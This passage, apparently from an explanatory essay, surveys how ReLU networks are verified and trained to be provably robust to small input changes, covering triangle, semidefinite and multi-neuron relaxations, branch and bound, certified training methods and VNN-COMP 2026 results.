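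These are some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each percentage is the share of test images that the network gets wrong, or can be made to get wrong, when every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$.

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Errors found by PGD | True error, from exact solver | Best bound with triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% |
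| On PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| To make a relaxed bound small | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |

The exact solver's results show that a weak attack is not the main cause of the gap between PGD and the verifier in the top two rows. On the ordinary network, the true error is at most 13.48%, but no choice of lines or triangles can prove that it is below 26.41%. The gap is much smaller for the network trained with a relaxation in mind.

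Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which an image is safe. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or PGD training, the radius at which PGD found an error was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the triangles could certify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the factor was 1.5 to 2. They tested only ten images per dataset because each computation took so much computing time.

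### Restoring the ties

The small network fails at the barrier because the verifier relaxes $a$ and $b$ separately. If it relaxes them together, the bound on $y$ is 0, because the reachable activations satisfy $a = b$ and so does every point of their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them.

Multi-neuron relaxation preserves some relations between neurons in a layer that are lost when each neuron is relaxed separately. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) explains a version called k-ReLU, which takes neurons in small groups. The verifier first bounds combinations of the neurons' inputs, such as their sum or difference, and then works out what those bounds imply for the outputs. Roth warns that the error from separate relaxation can grow from layer to layer because each layer's ranges depend on those before it.

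Joint bounds take much more computation, and the number of possible groups grows quickly, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes them only for a few neurons. It picks these neurons with the same rules of thumb that other verifiers use to decide where to split a problem, since those rules are already designed to find neurons whose separate relaxation is too loose.

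Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only its weighted sum, without considering the separate values that went into the sum. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 + v_2)$ with $v_1$ and $v_2$ between −1 and 1. At $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = -1$ the sum is 0, and the triangle allows any output up to 1. But the output can never exceed $v_1 + 1$ or $v_2 + 1$, and the second limit forces it to 0 here.

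A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such limits. The verifier doesn't need to list them, because a fast procedure finds the one that the adversary's current solution violates most. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. On the network with layers of 100 neurons, the faster one verified 279 images at 8.7 seconds each, while the triangles verified 201 at 50.5 seconds each. The slower one verified 429, still about half of the 842 images on which the attack failed. The method would not help in the small network, because each neuron there has only one input, which makes the new set the same triangle.

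Semidefinite relaxation restores ties by keeping track of products. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the fact that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is equivalent to three conditions:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0$$

The last condition contains products, which a linear program can't handle. The verifier therefore gives every product, such as $zx$ or $z^2$, its own entry in a table, which makes all three conditions linear in those entries. In a real situation, each entry is the product of two actual numbers, but the relaxation requires only that the table be positive semidefinite. This means that no squared linear expression has a negative average, a test that the three impossible coins passed.

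An example from Raghunathan's paper has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and asks for the maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The true answer is $2\varepsilon$. Triangles allow $3\varepsilon$, because they treat each sum as if it could be anywhere from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ whatever the other does. The table of products contains more information:

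$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4\varepsilon^2$$

The two sums therefore can't both be large, and the semidefinite bound is $(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon$, or about $2.41\varepsilon$. For random networks with $d$ inputs and $d$ hidden neurons, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the triangle bound grows like $d^2$ and the semidefinite bound only like $d^{1.5}$, so the semidefinite bound's advantage grows with network size.

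The tests used 1,000 MNIST images with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. One network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and had been trained to have small gradients. PGD found errors on 15% of the images, while the triangles failed to certify 97% and the semidefinite relaxation failed to certify 20%. On a deeper network trained against PGD, the attack found errors on 9%, the triangles certified none of the images, and the semidefinite relaxation left 18% uncertified. Both methods took $l$ and $u$ from interval arithmetic, which gives the exact ranges with one hidden layer, but tighter ranges would have helped the triangles in the deeper network. Each semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and each linear program about 5.

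More computation doesn't guarantee a better bound. In the small network, the semidefinite relaxation also gives 0.5. The adversary can present a table in which $x$ is −1 half the time and 1 half the time, $a$ is always correct and so averages 0.5, and $b$ is always 0. Setting $b = 0$ is wrong when $x = 1$, but the relaxation requires $b \ge x$ only on average, and $x$ averages 0.

Recent work tries to get the benefit of these semidefinite programs with as little computation as linear bounds need. Chiu and colleagues study adversaries with a limit on the total (Euclidean) size of the change to an image, so the permitted inputs form a ball. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface, which is 28 times as far for an image of 784 pixels. A verifier that encloses balls in boxes therefore lets the adversary choose points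 in those corners. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, added an ellipsoid to the box at each layer, but the ellipsoid's axes had to line up with the individual neurons. The new method also keeps the tilted shape that the weights produce, and it replaces the computationally demanding semidefinite condition with a stricter one that is easier to check.

The new method's benefit depends strongly on the network. Chiu and colleagues tested five networks trained without limits on their sensitivity to input changes, and the new method verified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, α-CROWN verified no images, SDP-CROWN verified 33%, and the new method verified 90.5% in about four seconds per image. The PGD attack failed on 98.5% of images, so a better verifier could add at most 8 points. On networks trained with limits on their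 sensitivity, the new method verified 2 to 11.5 points more images than SDP-CROWN.

### Spurious counterexamples

A spurious counterexample is an internal state that breaks the output condition but that no permitted input produces. In the small network, the state $x = 0$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ is an example, because both activations are 0 when $x = 0$. The hidden values 27 and 5 in the steering example are another.

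A spurious counterexample may still help find a real one. Koller and colleagues take the point where the zonotope reaches furthest into the forbidden outputs and look up the values of its shared variables, some of which describe the input and the rest relaxation errors. They discard the errors and run the real network on the input. This can't find a real counterexample in the small network, since every input gives $y = 0$.

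The state also shows where the relaxation is too loose. At $x = 0$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$, the value of $b$ is correct and the value of $a$ is off by 0.5. To exclude this state, the verifier should require $a$ to take its exact value.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers take freedom back by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. They can cut the range of an input, as ReluVal does, or fix an unstable neuron as on in one case and off in the other, so that it needs no relaxation in either. α,β-CROWN, a family of verifiers built on α-CROWN, splits on neurons roughly as follows:

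1. Compute $l$ and $u$ for all hidden neurons, and a bound on the output, with α-CROWN. If the bound meets the output condition, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron whose relaxation seems to loosen the bound a lot. Create one subproblem in which the neuron's input is at least 0 and another in which it is at most 0.
3. Bound the output again in each subproblem. Discard a subproblem if its bound meets the condition, or if its on/off choices contradict each other.
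4. Split the remaining subproblems further until none are left, a real counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The β in the name refers to the penalties used in step 3. Substituting lines back to the input would normally lose the condition that a neuron is on or off, so the verifier attaches a penalty β to each such condition. The adversary may still choose a point outside the subproblem, but each unit of violation worsens its objective by β. Chiu and colleagues optimize these penalties together with the other parameters of the bound.

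In the small network, one split on neuron $a$ is enough to prove $y \le 0$. If $a$ is on, then $a = x$, and the line $b \ge x$ gives $y \le x - x = 0$. If $a$ is off, then $a = 0$, and the line $b \ge 0$ gives $y \le 0$. Without the split, neither line proves this bound over the whole range. Splitting the input at $x = 0$ also works, since both neurons are stable in each half.

| Method | Bound on $y$ | Proves "at most 0.7" | Proves "at most 0.4" |
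| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 1 | no | no |
| Straight lines, $\alpha = 0$ or $1$ | 1 | no | no |
| Zonotope | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Straight lines, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Triangle | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Semidefinite | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Both neurons relaxed together | 0 | yes | yes |
| Straight lines with one split | 0 | yes | yes |

Intervals can also prove $y \le 0.4$ with enough splitting, but they need more pieces. On the half from 0 to 1 they still allow $y = 1$, because they treat $a$ and $b$ as independent even when both neurons are on. Their bound on any piece above 0 equals the width of the piece, so repeated halving has to go down to pieces of width 0.25, which makes five pieces in total. A tighter relaxation takes more computation per case but often needs fewer cases.

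The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. To prove that the exact problem is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle, into a question about a ReLU network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A simple translation uses one input $v$ between 0 and 1 for each letter and adds up two kinds of terms:

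- For each letter, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2v - 1)$. This equals 1 if $v$ is exactly 0 or 1 and is smaller otherwise.
- For each clause, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$, where $s$ adds $v$ for each plain letter and $1 - v$ for each negated one. This equals 1 if $s$ is at least 1 and is smaller otherwise.

The total reaches the number of letters plus the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays below that number could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Finding a counterexample is no harder than solving these puzzles, because a linear program can find the input once the right on/off pattern is known.

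Real networks are rarely that contrived, so it helps to get more information from each split. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, point out that existing verifiers usually compute the hidden neurons' ranges once, at the start, and don't update them after a split because that would take too long. Their method, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses each split to shrink the ranges with little extra computation. In the small network, "neuron $a$ is on" implies $x \ge 0$, so the verifier can clip the input range from $[-1, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$. This makes $b$ stable too, without splitting it.

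Bounds on the output are also useful for clipping. With $\alpha = 0$, the small network has the bound $y \le (x+1)/2$. This bound is too weak for the whole range, but it proves $y \le 0.4$ for every $x$ up to −0.2, so only the inputs from −0.2 to 1 remain. On that shorter range the upper line for $a$ is steeper, and together with $b \ge x$ it gives $y \le 0.2$, which proves the property without splitting any neuron.

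Zhou, Chavez and colleagues offer two versions of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs and recomputes all ranges from stored lines. Complete clipping uses the new conditions to tighten the ranges of individual neurons directly, which is more accurate but slower. On a set of ACAS Xu properties, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. Relaxed clipping left more subproblems but finished in about 150 seconds. The largest reduction in subproblems was 96%, on the lsnc benchmark, where the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long as no clipping.

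The extra accuracy matters most on problems that the verifier would otherwise not finish. One task was to prove that a neural network keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of positions and speeds. α,β-CROWN timed out after three days, both without clipping and with relaxed clipping. With complete clipping, it finished the proof in about 29 hours.

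## Training networks that can be proved robust

The verifiers described so far analyze a fixed network, so when they fail to prove a true property, they can only tighten the relaxation or split the problem. Certified training changes the network so that it behaves well even at the extra points a relaxation contains. Researchers can measure satisfiability by training a network against the relaxed adversary and checking how much accuracy it loses.

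Training on attacks alone doesn't make a network easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks of size 2/255, which can change each color value by up to 2 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. The network classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

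Adversarial training and certified training both try to lower the highest loss that any permitted input can cause, but computing that loss at every training step takes too long. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the inputs an attack finds, which is the left end of the chain of inequalities, and certified training lowers the verifier's bound, which is the right end.

Adding an adjustable output weight $w$ to the small network, so that $y = w(a - b)$ with $w = 1$ at the start, shows the difference between adversarial and certified training. Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal on real inputs, $y$ is 0 there whatever $w$ is, so changing $w$ can't reduce the adversarial training loss. But the interval bound is $y \le w$, so certified training lowers $w$. Once $w$ reaches 0.4, interval bounds prove the specification, and the output on real inputs is still 0.

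### Interval-bound training

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that this works on much larger networks. Their method trains on the cheapest bound available, the one from interval arithmetic. One training step on an image with the correct label $y$ goes as follows:

1. Give every pixel a range that extends by the budget $\varepsilon$ on either side of its actual value.
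2. Push the ranges through the network with interval arithmetic, as a verifier would.
3. Build the worst-case scores $\hat z$ from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.
4. Compute the ordinary loss on the actual scores $z$ and the same loss on $\hat z$, and mix them:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y)$$

5. Adjust the weights to lower $L$.

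Usually no single input produces all the scores in $\hat z$, so step 3 gives the adversary extra freedom. Gowal and colleagues remove some of this freedom by bounding the difference between two scores directly. If both scores depend on the same neuron, part of the neuron's effect cancels in the difference.

Training on these bounds from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower $\kappa$ to 1/2 and raise $\varepsilon$ to the target budget or somewhat above it. Meanwhile, the network adapts to the intervals, and bounds that would be very loose on an ordinary network become fairly tight.

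The method's results were the best available in 2018. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the verified error (the share of test images that are misclassified or not proved safe) fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. The method also produced the first provably robust model for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but only for downscaled images and a budget of 1/255. That model's verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a model that always gives the same answer.

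### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had trained on a tighter relaxation, the triangle. Solving the resulting linear program for every image and every wrong class is too slow, but any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, even if it isn't optimal. Wong and Kolter computed a good dual solution by running a slightly modified copy of the network backward.

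The backward pass resembles the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. It starts from the quantity to be bounded, such as the difference between two class scores, and works back toward the input, computing a coefficient for each neuron. A neuron that is always on passes its coefficient along unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to 0. An unstable neuron multiplies it by $u/(u-l)$ and may add a penalty to the bound for the freedom the relaxation allows there. At the input, the adversary gains $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

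For the small network with $w = 1$, the coefficients of $a$ and $b$ start at 1 and −1 and become 1/2 and −1/2. They cancel at $x$, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the input. The penalty is 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, which gives $y \le 0.5$, the same bound that the zonotope gives.

The pass needs bounds $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, which Wong and Kolter compute layer by layer with the same method. They warn that loose bounds give the adversary too much "freedom" to craft activations in later layers that no actual input produces. They then train the network to minimize the resulting bound on the loss, as they would any other loss.

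Their best-known early result was an MNIST network with a proven error below 5.8% under any attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The bound is also useful after training, when the correct label is unknown. If it proves that the network predicts the same label throughout the region around an input, that input can't be an adversarial example made with a perturbation of the permitted size. The check never misses such an example, but it can also flag inputs that aren't adversarial.

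### Attacks inside the relaxation

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) introduced convex layerwise adversarial training, or COLT. In every training round, a verifier tries to certify the network with a convex relaxation, an attacker searches that relaxation for a point where the proof fails, and the network trains on that point. When the relaxation describes a hidden layer, the attacker chooses activations directly, including combinations that no image produces.

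The small network's zonotope from earlier illustrates the idea. It has $a = \frac14 + \frac12 x + \frac14 e_a$ and $b = \frac14 + \frac12 x + \frac14 e_b$, and the attacker may set each of $x$, $e_a$ and $e_b$ to any value between −1 and 1.

1. The attacker starts with all three at 0, where $a = b = 0.25$ and $y = 0$.
2. The gradient shows that raising $e_a$ increases $y$, raising $e_b$ decreases it, and changing $x$ has no effect.
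3. The attacker climbs to $e_a = 1$ and $e_b = -1$, where $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $y = 0.5w$.
4. Training lowers $w$ until $y$ is acceptable at that point, which happens at $w = 0.8$.

PGD on the input would have left $w$ at 1. In the earlier table's terms, COLT trains on points found by searching an enlarged set. The loss this search finds can exceed the true worst case, but not the worst case over the relaxation.

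Training against an attack at a hidden layer is also less strict than training against a bound on the output. The attacker runs the later layers exactly, so it can only use the freedom that the relaxation has added up to that layer. A bound computed through the whole network adds more freedom at every later unstable neuron. But the later layers still contain ReLUs, so the attacker can get stuck and miss the worst point, and the network needs a separate proof after training. According to the code page for ETH Zurich's *COLT* (2020), certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

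On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% ordinary accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. The best competing results at the time were 71.5% and 54.0%. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already trained networks to resist changes to their hidden layers, but did not prove that they were robust.

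### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Training with intervals often gives better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though a tighter relaxation gives the adversary less freedom and so should be easier for a network to withstand. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and tested it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They scored each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinary network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

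| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals (exact formulas except at unstable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN lines, with intervals for the hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines, as in Wong and Kolter's method | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN lines throughout | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The best network under a tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as the best network under a looser one, because for any given network the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one does. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem for any pair in which one relaxation is strictly tighter, such as symbolic intervals compared with plain intervals. So some network reaches at least 86.8% with symbolic intervals, but training with symbolic intervals did not find it.

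Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. For example, a neuron might output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. For any $w$ from −1 to 1, the lowest true output is 1. CROWN chooses the lower line for the ReLU by comparing areas, and the choice switches at $w = 0$. If $w$ is at or just below 0, the line is $0$ and the lower bound on the output is 1. If $w$ is just above 0, the line is $x + w$ and the bound is $w$, which is close to 0. A tiny increase in $w$ can therefore lower the bound by almost 1, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect this drop. Symbolic intervals have similar jumps where an unstable neuron becomes stable.

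The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. Slanted lines have the slope $u/(u-l)$, which depends on the weights, and each later layer multiplies the complexity. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials, and for two hidden layers of 100 neurons their degree can be as high as 60,000. Gradient descent on such a function can get stuck in poor local optima.

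The experiments fit this account. The jumps appeared in real networks during training, and the ranking held across different starting weights, optimizers and learning rates. When Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the intervals, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% to 13.4%, so looseness isn't helpful in itself. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but each repair tended to damage another property, and none beat plain intervals. They couldn't determine how much each property contributes, which may vary with the dataset and the network.

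More elaborate training can avoid the problem. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combines interval bounds with CROWN, which consistently outperformed interval bounds alone in its experiments. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) also attributes the problem to discontinuity and sensitivity, and smooths the loss so that tight relaxations can be used in training.

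Christiano requires that a well-behaved model also be easy enough to obtain, so a network that gradient descent can't find doesn't meet this condition, even if it exists.

### What intervals can never prove

Intervals also have a limit that no training method can remove. Take three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be positive around 0 and negative around the other two. The points are 2 apart, so each can have a safe region with any radius below 1. One function that does this is

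$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For inputs within 0.9 of 0, the lowest true output is 0.1, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$ because it allows both ReLUs to output 0.9 at once. To achieve this, the relaxed adversary sets $x$ to 0.9 for one neuron and to −0.9 for the other.

Another network might avoid this particular failure, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape or size lets intervals prove all the true robustness claims in a one-dimensional problem with three points. For every such network, the interval proof fails on some region smaller than the full one.

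The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and each needs an interval proof of robustness within a radius of $\alpha$. No such network can meet this requirement for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. At a radius of 0.5, which leaves a gap of 1 between neighboring regions, nine points are too many. If no interval proof is required, one hidden layer is always enough to classify such points robustly.

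Mirman and colleagues think these results explain why certified accuracy had stalled far below ordinary accuracy. That goes further than the three-point theorem alone allows. An earlier theorem, which they cite, shows that any continuous function can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are also as accurate as desired. The two theorems are compatible because the three-point result requires one network to cover every radius up to the point where the regions touch. There the correct output has to pass through 0, and the slightest looseness in the bounds gives the wrong sign. If there is a gap between the regions, a deep enough network with interval proofs exists, but it may be enormous, or gradient descent may not be able to find it.

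### Mixing attacks with bounds

The best recent methods no longer train on a valid upper bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes losses that can move continuously between the loss under attack and the interval bound. The methods differ in how they combine the two:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under a PGD attack and the interval loss.
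- SABR first runs an attack, then computes intervals only for a small box around the point it found.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the second. The attack therefore searches a box of hidden activations, much as in COLT.
- CC-Dist, De Palma's own method, also trains the network to imitate the hidden activations of an adversarially trained teacher.
- AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, has the network imitate the teacher's output under attack and adds the interval loss separately.

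These losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier proves robustness after training, using branch and bound to prevent the adversary from making changes to internal activations that the network hasn't learned to withstand.

Melis and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results in June 2026. The figures for intervals, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP come from a benchmark that retrained these older methods, often with better results than the original papers reported. TAPS includes a variant that restricts the attack to a smaller box.

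| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
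| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, has a design that guarantees its output never changes by more than its input does. This works especially well at the 8/255 budget. At both budgets, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks, and CC-Dist has the highest ordinary accuracy.

The order of the top methods is uncertain. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure. They concede that more tuning could reduce the difference.

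Progress has been much greater at the smaller budget. Mixing attacks with bounds added about nine points of certified accuracy over intervals alone at 2/255, but only about half a point at 8/255. Gowal's network from 2018 already reached about 32% certified accuracy at 8/255, and eight years of work on ReLU networks have since added less than four points.

### What the accuracy cost implies for satisfiability

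How much performance a network loses through certified training depends heavily on the task and the budget. Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT network with its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture.

| Task and budget | Teacher, ordinary | AD-CERT, ordinary | AD-CERT, under AutoAttack | AD-CERT, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
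| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Training a network to be provably robust barely lowers its ordinary accuracy on MNIST at this budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 20 points, and the resulting network mislabels almost half of the unaltered images. That network's accuracy under attack is less than one point above its proved accuracy, so a better verifier could raise the proved figure very little. Any large improvement has to come from a network that is more accurate and more robust.

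Training for robustness to real attacks also lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports ordinary accuracies of 82% to 94% for CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained at 8/255. Where the architectures match directly, accuracy is 4.8 to 7.8 points lower than with ordinary training. These networks differ from those of Melis and colleagues, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But they are consistent with *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), which attributes the frequent preference for adversarial training partly to the higher error rates of certified networks.

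Whether the robustness condition can be satisfied therefore depends on how useful the network must also be. A network that ignores its input and always gives the same label withstands any adversary who can change only the input, but it is useless. At a perturbation size of 8/255, nobody has yet trained a ReLU network that is provably robust on most CIFAR-10 images and close to ordinary accuracy. Such a network may still exist, because training can miss better networks, as it does in the tightness paradox.

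The success of the mixed methods also suggests that training should demand good behavior on only part of a loose relaxation. Demanding it at every point sacrifices accuracy to handle situations that the verifier could have ruled out. On TinyImageNet, a harder image collection, Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the interval loss from 0.05 to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed when the weight became too small. The network with the highest certified accuracy had learned to withstand some of the changes available to the relaxed adversary, and the verifier handled the rest by splitting cases.

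These benchmarks require the correct label on every permitted image, while Christiano requires only acceptable behavior. A model allowed to decline to answer could meet his condition while losing less accuracy, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure how much it would lose.

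## What can be verified in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP is a good guide to what sound verification can handle, because the organizers run every tool themselves on machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered in 2026, and that the ranking lists 13 tools because two universities entered two each. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, where an instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. An extended track had another 245 instances from six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for.

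Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per instance in the regular track. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

| Tool | Place | Score | Instances solved | Share | Wrong answers |
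| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

The counts of wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't supply one. Of the winner's 3,164 results, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples.

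Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex took days on a single ACAS Xu property. Three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances, which cover ten properties, within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The overall share of solved instances overstates what verifiers can do, though. Almost a third of the regular track comes from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the winner's share falls to 90.9%. Many other instances are easy too. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that runs PGD and then bounds the output with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting into cases, solved almost half.

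Progress from one year to the next is also hard to measure. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year as well, solving 2,575 regular instances. The regular track has since gained eight benchmarks, so the rise to 3,164 solved instances is weak evidence that the verifiers improved. The organizers would like to add benchmarks for tracking progress.

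Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques such as zonotopes, optimized lines and case splitting. The organizers found no wrong answers in its results.

### What the benchmarks ask

The benchmarks differ greatly in the size of the network and in how much the adversary may change.

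| Benchmark | Parameters | Permitted inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 | a box of sentence embeddings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | ranges for five numbers | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | each color value may change by 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | changes to one pixel, several, or all of them | 18 of 18 |

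The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition, but if an adversary can change only a few pixels, most of its neurons stay stable and need no relaxation. The ViT networks are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their instances.

ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, the mechanism that language models also use. Attention multiplies activations together and takes exponentials, so a verifier has to bound these operations as well as ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, simplified the networks to make them verifiable. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use a kind of normalization that is easier to verify than the standard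 kind. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team removed images on which PGD found an error and images on which a basic verifier could already prove robustness, then kept 100 per network with a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

safeNLP is the benchmark closest to language models. One of its two networks has to recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other handles medical questions. The benchmark's authors built each specification as follows:

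1. Take a sentence of the class that the network should recognize, and generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters or words and by having a language model rephrase it.
2. Convert every variant into a list of 30 numbers (its embedding) with a separate, much larger encoder.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Require the small network to give the correct class at every point in the box.

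The adversary sets the embedding directly here, so it is a relaxed adversary for the system as a whole. The two leading tools proved 418 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 662. These counterexamples may be spurious, since most points in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence. The proofs cover a new rewording only if its embedding falls inside the box, and they establish nothing about how the encoder behaves.

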